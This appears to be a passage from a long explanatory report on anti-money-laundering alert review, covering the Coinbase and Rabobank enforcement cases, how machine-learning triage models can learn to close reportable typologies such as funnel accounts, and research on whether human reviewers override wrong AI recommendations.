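Coinbase's monitoring system raised alerts, but the company had too few people to review them. Compared with January 2020, Coinbase had 15 times as many customer sign-ups in May 2021 and 25 times as many transactions in November 2021. By the end of 2021, more than 100,000 alerts were awaiting review, many of them months old. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* describes how the company responded.

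Coinbase told the department it could clear the backlog by the end of February 2022. It hired more than a thousand contractors to "burn through" the alerts, and in April it reported that the backlog was gone. But its own quality reviews had found serious faults in some contractors' work by March. In May it hired an audit firm to check three contractors (evidently companies, not individuals) that had together cleared about 73,000 alerts. The firm reported in July that more than half of the alerts it sampled had failed the check. Coinbase told the department about the problem that month.

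In a sample of 186 of one contractor's alerts, 96 per cent failed. If the sample was random, the true failure rate was probably between about 92 and 98 per cent. But the sample covered only one kind of alert, and the rate may not hold for the rest of the contractor's work. Coinbase decided to review all of that contractor's alerts again, roughly 11,000 in total. In August, after discussion with the independent monitor the department had required, Coinbase added about 41,000 alerts from a second contractor, whose failure rate on one kind of alert was 73 per cent. Together these make up about 52,000 of the 73,000 alerts.

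The "more than half" figure doesn't represent the whole workforce, because Coinbase sent these three contractors' work for audit when it already suspected a problem. A correctly closed alert can also fail a quality check because the reviewer skipped a step or wrote a poor explanation. The department did not publish how many SARs the second review produced. It identified examples of possible money laundering, drug trafficking and activity linked to child sexual abuse material that Coinbase should have caught earlier. It attributed these to the backlog, so some of the harm came from delay rather than careless closures.

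Workload does not seem to explain the errors by itself. The backlog of just over 100,000 alerts, divided among just over a thousand people, came to about 100 each over several weeks. The true load was probably higher, because new alerts kept arriving and the contractors may not all have worked throughout. But the department put more emphasis on training that was inadequate for so many new people, poor attendance records and weak checks of the contractors' quality control. The 96 per cent failure rate on one kind of alert also looks more like the result of a misunderstood procedure than of fatigue, which should produce less consistent mistakes.

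The deadline may have made this worse. Once Coinbase had promised its regulator an empty queue by February, the visible measure of success was closing alerts, and a bad closure reduced the backlog as much as a good one. This is an inference from the sequence of events, because the order does not cover how the contractors were paid or what daily targets they had. Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance. New York announced the settlement on 4 January 2023, according to the legal publisher JD Supra.

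### Rabobank: customers whom nobody had to check again

Rabobank's Californian subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct an OCC examination. In the facts attached to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2018), the bank admitted that managers told staff to clear alerts at a daily rate that the head of the monitoring unit knew they could not meet while investigating properly. During parts of 2011, three analysts handled about 2,300 alerts a month. Over 20 eight-hour days, that is 38 alerts per analyst per day, or less than 13 minutes per alert if they did nothing else.

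To meet the targets, the bank created a "Verified List" of customers whom staff were not to review further, even if their activity later changed. The list grew from fewer than ten customers in 2009 to more than 1,000 by 2012, and managers pressed staff to add accounts aggressively. High-risk customers then made at least $100 million in suspicious transactions, and the bank did not file SARs or close their accounts in time.

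An exemption can be sensible if a firm has established why a customer keeps setting off the same rule. If the produce company proved that it sells at markets in Chicago, its next alert for cash deposits there would need less work. But that proof wouldn't explain a later wire to a textile manufacturer. Rabobank's list exempted the customer rather than the explained pattern, so it defeated the main purpose of continued monitoring, which is to notice change.

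A second policy let staff accept a customer's explanation even when the explanation was itself suspicious. Travellers must report cash above $10,000 that they carry across the US border. Some customers said they were splitting large withdrawals into smaller ones so that they could take the money to Mexico without filing those reports, and the bank treated this as grounds not to file a SAR. One business in Tecate, on the border, had several people withdraw more than $1 million a year, often in amounts of $9,500 at different times on the same day. The bank had already detected this pattern and reported the customer for it between 2004 and 2009, but it filed nothing on it from 2010 until August 2012.

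Managers also kept one account open after a warning because the Calexico branch wanted more of the customer's business. The warning, emailed in February 2010, was that the customer was depositing cash and wiring it the next day to currency exchanges in Mexico. This fits the black market peso exchange, in which criminals use apparently legitimate trade or currency deals to turn drug dollars into pesos. A court order led to the seizure of the customer's accounts in August 2011, but the bank did not file its first SAR on the customer until October 2012.

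Rabobank forfeited about $369 million, the value of the suspicious transactions it had reported late or not at all. Unusually, it also accepted that the funds were the proceeds of crime or traceable to it. In most cases, a late SAR establishes only that the bank should have been suspicious.

In 2012, a newly hired executive noticed almost as soon as she took over the programme that staff had stopped filing follow-up SARs on activity they had previously reported. She warned senior management. The bank put her on leave in February 2013 and later dismissed her. Another manager reported concerns to the OCC that April and was demoted about two weeks later.

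### How far these failures apply to AI

None of these firms blamed a learned model for closing alerts. Security Blanket comes closest, since it ranked customers by a score, but people chose how many of its alerts to investigate. At Rabobank, managers decided who went on the list, and at Coinbase, people closed the alerts. The cases show that firms wrongly suppress and close alerts on a large scale, but not how often AI does so. They don't give an overall rate for human reviewers either, because authorities pursued these firms after something had gone wrong, and many of the samples came from the parts of their work that already looked worst.

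Some of these failures could recur in AI-assisted review, though the examples here are inferences from how the original failures happened. A bank that reviews only the 500 alerts that a machine-learning model scores highest would recreate U.S. Bank's cap, though a better ranking would miss fewer cases worth investigating. A model trained on Rabobank's decisions could learn to treat the bank's "verified" customers as safe. An AI agent could clear Coinbase's backlog faster than a thousand contractors, but if it handled one kind of alert wrongly, it could repeat the mistake on every alert of that kind.

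People inside U.S. Bank, Coinbase and Rabobank knew about their firms' failures before the regulator had the full facts, a problem that better detection would not solve either. U.S. Bank had its test results, Coinbase had its quality reviews, and a Rabobank executive told senior management what was wrong.

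## How does a triage model come to rate a typology match as low risk?

Managers at U.S. Bank and Rabobank chose which activity their staff would not examine. A triage model can have the same effect without anyone making that choice, because it estimates risk from the bank's own past decisions. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from tests on old or synthetic transactions and from research on other prediction tasks. None of it measures how often models in live use wrongly close typology matches.

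### Training a model and choosing a cut-off

A bank trains a supervised model on old alerts whose outcomes are known. It labels each alert 1 if it ended in a SAR and 0 if someone closed it, and describes the alert with a list of numbers, called features, such as the cash deposited in the past week. An algorithm searches for combinations of features that separate the 1s from the 0s. The result is a formula that turns a new alert's features into a score, usually an estimate of the chance that the alert will end in a SAR.

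The bank then needs a cut-off score below which alerts close. Staff run the model on a later batch of alerts that they kept out of the training, and count how many alerts each possible cut-off would close and how many SARs it would lose. A higher cut-off closes more alerts but loses more SARs, so the bank has to judge how bad a missed SAR is compared with a needless escalation.

Naser Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021) used real data from an unnamed bank in *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*. The data covered about half a million transfers that the bank's rules had flagged over roughly a year, with a label for whether each was part of a suspicious activity report. They scored accounts day by day, and counted an account as suspicious on any day when it sent or received a reported transfer. Less than 3 per cent of the flagged accounts were suspicious.

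The researchers began with around 400 features of each account's own history, such as totals and averages over periods from one day to two months, and kept the 100 or so that helped most. They trained 50 models on the oldest 60 per cent of the data, chose between them on the next 10 per cent, and tested on the most recent 30 per cent. They aimed to remove 80 per cent of the false positives while keeping as many suspicious accounts as possible. The best model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, kept close to 80 per cent of the suspicious accounts.

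To add information about each account's connections, the researchers drew a graph with accounts as points and transfers as arrows between them. Counting the senders and recipients of each account and of its direct neighbours raised recall by 11.6 percentage points. They also ran 50 random walks from each account along the arrows, recording how often and how soon a walk reached an account already known to be suspicious. Both sets of features together raised recall by 15.5 points. But the random walks relied on knowing the outcome of every earlier alert immediately, and investigations take time. When the researchers allowed for that delay, the walks added nothing to the counts, which still brought recall to roughly 90 per cent on their own.

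At those rates, the produce company's bank would close 7,600 of the 9,500 alerts that don't merit a report and 50 of the 500 that do.

### What newer models report

Andreescu, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Money Laundering Compliance Using Feature Engineering with SQL Analytics, TF-IDF and Oversampling*, report a model with 99.1 per cent recall. Its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged cases that are correct, was only 0.528. Based on these two figures, about 36 per cent of the flagged cases were correct, so the high recall came with many false alarms. The researchers compared cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.115 because the choice of cut-off affects the balance between missed cases and false alarms.

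*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who pass criminal money through their own accounts. The system ran for a month in a live environment with three analysts. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61 per cent under the old rules to over 89 per cent, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so the number of worthwhile alerts roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269. This is encouraging, but the share of worthwhile alerts does not measure how many mules the system missed.

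Language models can also do triage. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, gave a model retrieved evidence on each alert and had it recommend dismissing, monitoring or escalating. They then changed key facts, for instance by removing a link to a high-risk counterparty, to check whether the recommendation changed sensibly. The model's F1 score for escalation was 0.62 on synthetic data.

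*Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) proposes placing a model after a bank's rules, much as Naser Eddin and colleagues did. It warns that banks that automate aggressively without anyone validating the alerts are more likely to be fined.

### The labels are old decisions

All of these scores depend on the labels, and a label of 0 usually means only that someone closed the alert. Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025), whose *AMLgentex* project included staff from Handelsbanken and Swedbank, point out that an investigator who wrongly closes a case adds a false negative to the training data. Convictions could correct some labels, but banks rarely hear about them.

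The labels that mark cases as laundering are uncertain too. In the insurance data behind *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), a laundering case was a claim that the insurer had denied and reported after a limited investigation. According to public court records, none of the reported cases had led to a prosecution for money laundering. *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (2026) describes such labels as so scarce and subjective that supervised learning is almost infeasible.

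Wrong labels do the most harm when the mistakes follow a pattern. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* covers methods for data in which only some of the true cases carry a label. It defines a "propensity score", the chance that a true case with given features receives one. If reviewers never report an innocent alert, a model trained on their decisions estimates:

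score = chance that the alert is reportable × chance that reviewers report it if it is

Suppose two kinds of alert are each reportable 10 per cent of the time. Reviewers recognise nine in ten of the reportable alerts of the first kind but only one in ten of the second, perhaps because "cash-intensive business" is a convenient explanation. A model trained on their decisions will score the two kinds at 9 and 1 per cent. With a cut-off of 2 per cent, it closes every alert of the second kind, including the reportable ones that reviewers used to catch.

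If reviewers had missed the same share of both kinds, the scores would be too low but the ranking would be right. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* similarly distinguishes random from systematic labelling errors in medical data. Random errors increase the number of examples a model needs and can make it look worse than it is. Systematic errors, such as underdiagnosing one group of patients, are a form of bias.

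Testing on later alerts does not reveal the problem if the same reviewers labelled them. If the model closes a funnel account that they also closed, its answer is scored as correct. Old closures can also affect the model's features. In the random walks that Naser Eddin and colleagues used, an account looks less risky if reviewers wrongly cleared its neighbours. Torres and colleagues' system can retrieve earlier cases and their outcomes as evidence, so a bad closure could influence the next recommendation without any retraining. These last two effects are inferences from how the systems work, and the researchers did not test for them.

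### Recall of 95 per cent, with most funnel accounts closed

Suppose the produce company's bank introduces a model that closes 6,000 of its 10,000 monthly alerts, including 25 of the 500 reportable ones.

| | Alerts | Closed by the model | Reportable | Reportable and closed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funnel-account rule | 150 | 120 | 20 | 12 | 40% |
| All other rules | 9,850 | 5,880 | 480 | 13 | 97% |
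| Total | 10,000 | 6,000 | 500 | 25 | 95% |

The model has closed most of the alerts on real funnel accounts, but a manager who sees only the totals has good reason to be pleased, since the bank has removed 60 per cent of its alerts and kept 95 per cent of the reportable ones. Funnel accounts make up only 4 per cent of reportable alerts, so they barely affect overall recall. If the model closed all 20 of these alerts, recall would fall only to 93 per cent.

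The closed funnel-account alerts are also a bad set to leave unread. Twelve of the 120 (10 per cent) are reportable, twice the rate in the bank's whole queue before triage. Among the other closures, the rate is about one in 450. By the decision rule given earlier, closing alerts with a 10 per cent chance of being reportable makes sense only if a miss is less than nine times as bad as a needless escalation. The bank could exempt the funnel-account rule from automatic closure, but only if someone has calculated recall by typology.

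A typology can score low just because it is rare, even if every label is correct. A decision tree sorts alerts into final groups and gives each group one score. Naser Eddin and colleagues tried minimum group sizes between 100 and 200 to stop the trees from fitting coincidences. With a minimum of 200, a typology with 60 past alerts must share its group with at least 140 other alerts. If most of those are innocent, they lower the group's score.

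Published results also vary widely by pattern. *Exploring the In-Context Learning Capabilities of LLMs for Money Laundering Detection* (2025) gave a language model synthetic transactions as a graph and tested which patterns it could name. The model identified about 82 per cent of fan-in patterns, in which many accounts pay one, but only 54 per cent of patterns with a random structure. Fan-in is the closest of these patterns to a funnel account, so a funnel account's shape is not especially hard to recognise when all the payments are visible.

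Even a full breakdown by typology would leave out laundering that fits no defined pattern. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) notes that some laundering transactions in the synthetic data it used match none of the eight defined patterns.

### What happens when the bank retrains

Nobody investigates the 6,000 alerts that the software closed, so the bank never finds out which of them were reportable. *The Selective Labels Problem* describes this kind of problem as arising when people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. If a judge denies bail, for instance, the court never learns whether the defendant would have failed to appear.

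Suppose the bank retrains its model on last month's alerts and counts every software closure as innocent. Suppose too that reviewers correctly reported all 475 reportable alerts that stayed open, and that next month's alerts are similar. The records would then show 8 of 150 funnel-account alerts as reportable (5 per cent), when the true figure was 20 (13 per cent). The effect on next month's alerts depends on the model and on how the bank sets its cut-off.

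The error stays the same if the bank keeps the same cut-off and the features clearly separate the 120 closed alerts from the 30 that stayed open. Alerts like the 30 still score about 27 per cent, because 8 of them were reportable. Alerts like the 120 now score zero, but the old model was already closing them. The bank still misses about 25 reportable alerts a month, or 300 a year, but its records show recall of 100 per cent because every reportable alert it knows about stayed open. Lowering the cut-off later won't find the missing funnel accounts, because the new model rates them as harmless.

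If the two groups overlap, the error can grow. An alert that resembles both gets its score partly from each, so the false zeros in one group lower that score. Some alerts that stayed open last month will then fall below the cut-off, and their closures will enter the next round of training as more false zeros.

A recall target can make the error grow even if the features separate the alerts well. Suppose that at each retraining the bank picks the highest cut-off that keeps 95 per cent of the reportable alerts on record. If there are 500 reportable alerts, the record contains only 475 of them after the first month. The new cut-off can close 5 per cent of those, or about 24, in addition to the 25 already missing from the record. True recall falls from 95 per cent to 90, then 86, 81 and 77 in the following rounds, although the bank measures 95 per cent each time.

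Research on other tasks supports the general mechanism. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) cites a healthcare system whose earlier errors made its predictions worse over time. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied image and language models retrained partly on their own outputs. It found that retraining could make a model more useful while also amplifying its biases. It also found that this amplification is limited if the model stays well calibrated, which roughly means that its outputs occur in the right proportions. A hard cut-off breaks that condition, because a group of alerts that is 10 per cent reportable is recorded as 0 per cent reportable.

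The bank could instead leave software closures out of the training data. That would avoid false labels but provide no true ones. Of the remaining funnel-account alerts, 27 per cent would be reportable, so the new model might overrate the risk of the whole typology, or it might give more or less arbitrary scores to alerts unlike any that people had reviewed. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard statistical corrections often fail here. One such correction gives extra weight to reviewed cases that resemble the unreviewed ones, but below a fixed cut-off there may be no reviewed cases to weight.

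De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' consistent decisions to fill some of the gap. This should work well for alerts that reviewers consistently get right, but it would be harmful for funnel accounts if all the reviewers had been closing them for the same bad reason. To learn the true rate, the bank must have people investigate some of the alerts the model would close.

### Patterns spread over several alerts

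The produce company was fairly easy to recognise because its nine deposits went into one account. Suppose its owner instead sets up three companies, each with an account that receives three deposits totalling about $25,000 in a single Midwestern city. Each alert seems to involve a small business with one out-of-state market. A model that scores the alerts separately may close all three, even though together they would justify an investigation.

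A model can also miss a pattern that is spread over time. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023) notes that a laundering scheme can be as simple as one person making small cash deposits over a long period. The longest account histories that Naser Eddin and colleagues used went back two months. Their graph worked best when it kept legitimate transfers for one day and suspicious ones for about 30, which improved average recall and greatly reduced computing. But once reviewers have cleared a transfer, the link it created soon drops out of the graph. A slow pattern whose early steps looked innocent could therefore lose its connections, though the researchers did not test that.

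Other patterns cross banks. Östman and colleagues simulated 100,000 accounts at 12 institutions, and some laundering patterns in their data involved seven of them. *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), which also used synthetic data, found that how much a bank would gain from information held elsewhere depended on the pattern. For fan-in, two simple counts of an account's connections helped more than a richer summary did. For cycles, in which money returns to where it started, the payment that completes the loop may be visible only to another bank. In fan-out patterns, one account makes all the payments, so its own bank already sees them all, and the additional data only introduced noise.

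### New typologies

A triage model may handle a new typology worse than a rare one. Few SARs mentioned funnel accounts before FinCEN's 2014 advisory. If reviewers had been closing alerts on these accounts because they did not know the pattern, a model trained on their decisions would have had many examples of funnel accounts, most labelled innocent.

Östman and colleagues tested what happens when launderers change their methods. Their simulated launderers used three patterns for 56 days and then switched to three others. Models trained on the first period did worse as the test period moved into the second, recovered for a while, and then declined again. They recovered because two of the new patterns begin with a fan-in or fan-out step, which the models had already learned. A new typology may therefore be partly detectable if it reuses old steps. But the simulated launderers did not respond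 to getting caught, and real ones may avoid the steps that a bank detects.

Adding artificial training examples does not obviously help. Andreescu and colleagues used a generator to create additional SAR customers, and describe the results as new, unseen fraud patterns. But the generator imitates customers the bank reported, so it has little basis for producing a scheme whose alerts reviewers always closed.

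Another option is to drop the labels and look for unusual activity, as *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns* does. *Machine learning methods to detect money laundering in the Bitcoin blockchain* (2020) found this impossible in its own data, because illicit transactions were in the same clusters as ordinary ones. A funnel account that resembles a produce wholesaler could be hard to detect for the same reason.

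### Rules and people also miss cases

A model that closes reportable alerts may still improve on what the bank had before. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, compared a model with simple rules on 1.43 million synthetic transactions, of which about 1,697 were laundering. The rules flagged any transaction that was above a high threshold or between banks in different places. They caught 525 cases, missed 1,172 and raised nearly 152,000 false alerts.

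The model's result depended almost entirely on the cut-off. The researchers preferred a strict one, chosen so that about 90 per cent of alerts would be correct. At that setting, the model raised only 72 alerts and missed 1,633 cases. If it had instead flagged the top-scoring 5 per cent of transactions, it would have caught 34 per cent of the laundering, slightly more than the 31 per cent that the rules caught by flagging about 11 per cent of transactions. Most of the model's misses at the strict setting were mid-sized payments. Nahimana and Gaba link these to fan-in schemes that blend into ordinary retail trade, though they counted misses by amount rather than by typology.

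A model can also free time for difficult cases. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review, reports that a model tested at the Norwegian bank DNB cut manual reviews by 51 per cent while detecting 80 per cent of suspicious cases. At the produce company's bank, 25 reviewers have 24 minutes for each of 10,000 alerts. If the model closes 6,000 and the bank keeps all its staff, the reviewers have an hour for each of the remaining 4,000. Reportable cases rise from 5 to 12 per cent of the queue, which should help if people search less when such cases are rare.

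Suppose that reviewers without the model would keep open 80 per cent of reportable alerts, or 400 a month. With the model, they would do better overall if they kept open at least 85 per cent of the 475 that reach them, which seems achievable with more than twice the time. Extra care could not make up the loss for funnel accounts, however, because reviewers would have kept open 16 of the 20 without the model and can keep open at most 8 with it.

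A randomised trial could establish which effect is larger. The bank would randomly assign half its alerts to reviewers who work with the model and half to reviewers who work without it, and give both groups the same hours. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains why this works even though nobody knows which closed alerts should have been reported. Random assignment gives both groups about the same number of reportable alerts. If the reviewers with the model file 215 justified SARs and those without it file 200, the reviewers with the model missed about 15 fewer, however many each group missed in total.

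The method assumes that the outcome of an investigation does not depend on who or what escalated the alert. The decision to file a SAR is partly subjective, so investigators should not see the model's score. The method also assumes that a decision on one alert does not affect another, so the bank should assign linked customers to the same half. The bank would also have to count SARs by typology. With about ten reportable funnel accounts a month in each half, it could take a year to distinguish 40 per cent recall from 60 per cent.

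Running the model in the background while people make all the decisions is safer but less informative. D'Amour explains that the outcome stays unknown for every case that people turned down and the software would have accepted. For a bank, these are the alerts that reviewers closed and the model would have kept open. If there were 3,000 of them, anywhere from none to all could in principle have been reportable.

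## Do reviewers override a wrong recommendation to close?

The triage model at the produce company's bank closes 6,000 of the month's 10,000 alerts, leaving reviewers to decide the other 4,000, of which 475 are reportable. Suppose the bank also gives the reviewers a language-model tool that recommends a decision on each alert and drafts the reason. The tool recommends closing 3,400 of the 4,000, including 75 that are reportable. The bank is relying on its reviewers to notice those 75 and escalate them despite the recommendation.

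There is very little direct evidence on whether alert reviewers override a wrong recommendation to close. Most of the evidence below comes from fraud analysts, child-welfare workers and radiologists, whose work only partly resembles alert review.

### Why the override rate says little

Automation bias leads reviewers to follow the tool's wrong advice despite other available evidence. Reviewers can also make the opposite error and override correct advice. An override can escalate a case the tool recommended closing or close one it recommended escalating.

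| The tool's advice | Alerts | If the reviewer follows it | If the reviewer overrides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, rightly | 3,325 | Correct closure | Needless escalation |
| Close, wrongly | 75 | Missed report | Rescued report |
| Escalate, rightly | 400 | Justified escalation | Missed report |
| Escalate, wrongly | 200 | Needless escalation | Correct closure |

Suppose reviewers escalate 5 per cent of the alerts that the tool recommended closing, or 170 a month. Those 170 would include about four of the 75 reportable alerts if reviewers chose at random, and all 75 if they chose well. A manager who sees only the 5 per cent rate can't tell which happened. An override rate that also counts alerts reviewers closed against the tool's recommendation is even less informative, because a hundred overrides could be mostly reportable alerts caught or a hundred missed.

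The yield of the overrides is more useful, and the bank can calculate it easily because each of these 170 alerts gets a fuller investigation. If only four end in a SAR, the reviewers are doing no better than chance, whereas 75 SARs would mean that 44 per cent of the overrides were justified. A high yield can also mislead, because reviewers who override only the ten most blatant cases might produce nine SARs and still miss 66 reportable alerts.

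The bank most needs to know what share of wrong recommendations its reviewers override. It can't calculate this from ordinary records, because nobody investigates the alerts that reviewers agreed to close. Researchers can estimate it better by using cases whose correct answers they already know.

### What alert reviewers have told researchers

No bank appears to have published how often its alert reviewers override a model, or how often they are right to. The most direct evidence comes from *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022), which reports 23 interviews from a European bank. The bank was testing a model that gave a score from 1 to 100 to alerts raised by some of its simpler rules. In one version, software closed the lowest-scoring alerts without investigators ever seeing them, which cut their workload by about 20 per cent. In the other, investigators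 could see whether an alert was rated low, medium or high risk, and made the decision themselves.

One investigator had never looked closely at the numbers but knew the three levels, and said that this "absolutely influences the way I would treat an alert". Another thought the score might help some colleagues decide but also create a "mental bias". A planner who distributed the alerts did not know what a low score meant and could not recall any document that explained it.

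Gerlings and Constantiou concluded that investigators may put little effort into alerts with low scores. They did not measure effort or compare decisions with correct answers, so their interviews show that staff felt influenced by the scores but not how many errors this caused. They also found no sign that staff distrusted the model in either version. When the score was visible, investigators became answerable for closures again, but they had to make those decisions with a score that nobody had explained to them.

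*AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (Bagashvili, 2025), a master's thesis, measured how quickly and accurately anti-money-laundering staff worked with and without an AI tool. In the experiment, 52 employees of a Georgian bank each did two tasks with the tool and two without. The tasks were reviewing a contract in Slovak, summarising a company from a Russian document, searching for bad press about a company, and checking the background of someone who wanted to open an account. With the tool, the average time fell from 28 to 14 minutes and accuracy rose. Most participants also said they felt confident in the results. But none of the tasks was closing an alert, and the procedure did not include planting errors in the tool's output, so the experiment doesn't show whether staff would override a wrong recommendation to close. Other work on oversight in this field, such as *Dynamic Trust Modulation and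 Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems* (2025), offers a conceptual framework instead of measurements.

### Fraud analysts who see a risk score

Fraud review at online shops is probably the closest task that researchers have measured. A model scores each payment, and analysts examine those with inconclusive scores. They read billing details, device data and the customer's history, much as an alert reviewer does, then approve or decline the payment. Approving a fraudulent payment corresponds to closing a reportable alert.

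In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three professional analysts real payments from an online retailer, half of them fraudulent. The analysts judged 200 from the records alone, then 200 with the model's risk score, and finally 300 with each of three kinds of explanation. Each explanation listed the six facts that had moved the score most and whether each had raised or lowered it.

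When analysts saw the score, their average decision time fell from 60 seconds to 45, but their accuracy fell from 62 to 51 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. They caught 25 per cent of the fraud instead of 36, though that difference could be due to chance. Explanations raised accuracy to between 57 and 60 per cent, but the gain over the score alone could also be due to chance.

A second study of the same three analysts reversed the result on accuracy, which rose from 77 to 82 per cent when they saw the score. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) used the true fraud rate of 15 per cent and 500 payments for each condition. It also let the analysts escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they could in their normal work.

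The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who approved every payment would have been right 85 per cent of the time. The analysts became more accurate by wrongly declining fewer legitimate payments, while the share of fraud they caught stayed at about 49 per cent. When Amarasinghe and colleagues weighted the errors by their cost to the retailer, the score's only significant benefit was speed.

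Escalations for a second opinion, the result most relevant to alert review, fell from 5.9 to 2.2 per cent of payments when the analysts could see the score. The analysts also said they were sure of their decision 24 per cent of the time instead of 12, but they caught no more fraud. If a score has the same effect on alert reviewers, fewer alerts will get the fuller investigation in which someone might find a payment like the wire to the textile manufacturer.

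In the second study, explanations made the analysts slower than the score alone did and surer of their decisions, but did not significantly improve those decisions. The researchers also tested some explanations built from random facts and others built from irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts rated these explanations poorly but did not escalate more often, and performed about as well as before. This result is worrying for a bank that expects reviewers to reject a poorly reasoned closure note.

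The study had only three analysts, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may account for some of the differences. The random and irrelevant explanations came last, and the researchers suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations altogether by then. But radiology offers some support. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covers an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues that used cases manipulated to mislead radiologists. About one in five of these cases still led to a biased decision when the radiologists could see a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on.

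Neither fraud study reports how well the analysts did when the score was wrong. Both studies measure the overall effect of seeing a score, which combines the help from correct scores with the harm from wrong ones.

### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County gave researchers a chance to separate the two. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies the county's child-welfare hotline, where staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, staff saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home or become the subject of another call. The highest-risk cases also carried a flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

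The fault fed some wrong inputs into the model, often by replacing part of a family's history with zeros, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced.

Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low but only about 30 per cent of the others. They investigated cases that should have been flagged at about the same rate whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Staff also corrected some mistaken flags, but to a lesser extent, investigating 57 per cent of the cases flagged by mistake compared with 66 per cent of all flagged cases.

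A recalculated score is only an estimate, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that the staff were right. But social workers later visited the investigated families. In the same 11-to-15 range, they opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. The staff had apparently recognised real need. They also took some account of the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71 per cent of the cases that met the criteria for the flag, up from 58 per cent, while the overall share of calls investigated stayed at about 45 per cent.

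This is the most encouraging evidence on wrongful closure, because it comes from trained people doing their real work and concerns errors that could have left a child without help. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that it went well because staff still had the call itself and the county's records, including the history the model had misread, and had learned the job before the score existed. The tool also gave only a number. A summary of its inputs might have exposed the fault or persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the records.

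Reviewers who open the full account have some of the same protection. If a broken data feed left the produce company's outgoing payments out of the model's input, an experienced reviewer could still see the wire and override the score. But errors that a model has learned from reviewers' past closures are harder to catch, because reviewers may share the model's bias, whereas the call screeners' judgement was independent of the fault in the software.

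Alert reviewers also never hear from a worried neighbour or teacher, and escalation is much rarer for them than investigation is at the hotline. Experience may matter too. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who had never worked without the score would do as well. Banks will face the same question as reviewers who learned the work before the tools arrived leave.

### Why advice to close may be harder to resist

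Researchers divide automation bias errors into errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine did not flag a problem. Accepting a wrong recommendation to close resembles an error of omission because nothing more happens. A wrong recommendation to escalate sends the alert to an investigator, who may discover the mistake, but nobody has a reason to look again after a wrong closure.

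Mammography provides the best test of whether people handle the two kinds of wrong advice differently. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience, as they examined 60 cases twice. The readers first worked unaided, then six weeks later used a commercial AI product that marks suspicious regions. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 cases without cancer where it had marked something.

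On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the experienced readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. A typical reader found ten of these cancers unaided but only five or six with the AI. On the cases that the AI marked falsely, the readers did better with it, correctly clearing 39 per cent instead of 21.

The eye-tracking suggests that the readers searched less. On the missed cancers, their gaze paused 0.44 times a second with the AI, down from 0.47 without it. Pauses also became shorter, but accounts differ on which cases. The researchers' abstract reports this for the falsely marked cases, whereas AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports it for the missed cancers. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that correct suggestions did not change how the readers looked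 at the images.

Gaze changed by only about 6 per cent, while detection almost halved. Reduced searching therefore probably doesn't explain the whole drop, unless the readers skipped the areas that mattered most. Some of them may have looked at a cancer, felt unsure, and dismissed the doubt because the area was not marked. The equivalent for a bank reviewer would be to see the deposits in distant cities and dismiss the doubt because the tool had recommended closure.

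The readers might also have become less willing to call anything suspicious when they had the AI, which would explain both the missed cancers and the better handling of false marks. AuntMinnie describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers wrongly marked when unaided, but only two did with the AI. The AI had put three marks on the images, with suspicion scores of 10 to 35 per cent, and the readers may have found such low numbers reassuring. This explanation is at least as worrying as the first for missed cases, since a general reluctance to flag also leads to closures.

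The effect would probably differ in size in ordinary practice, because the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a usable product would be, and the readers had little experience with such tools. More experience would not necessarily help. Hall quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experts used to a good system may overlook a decline in its performance after an update.

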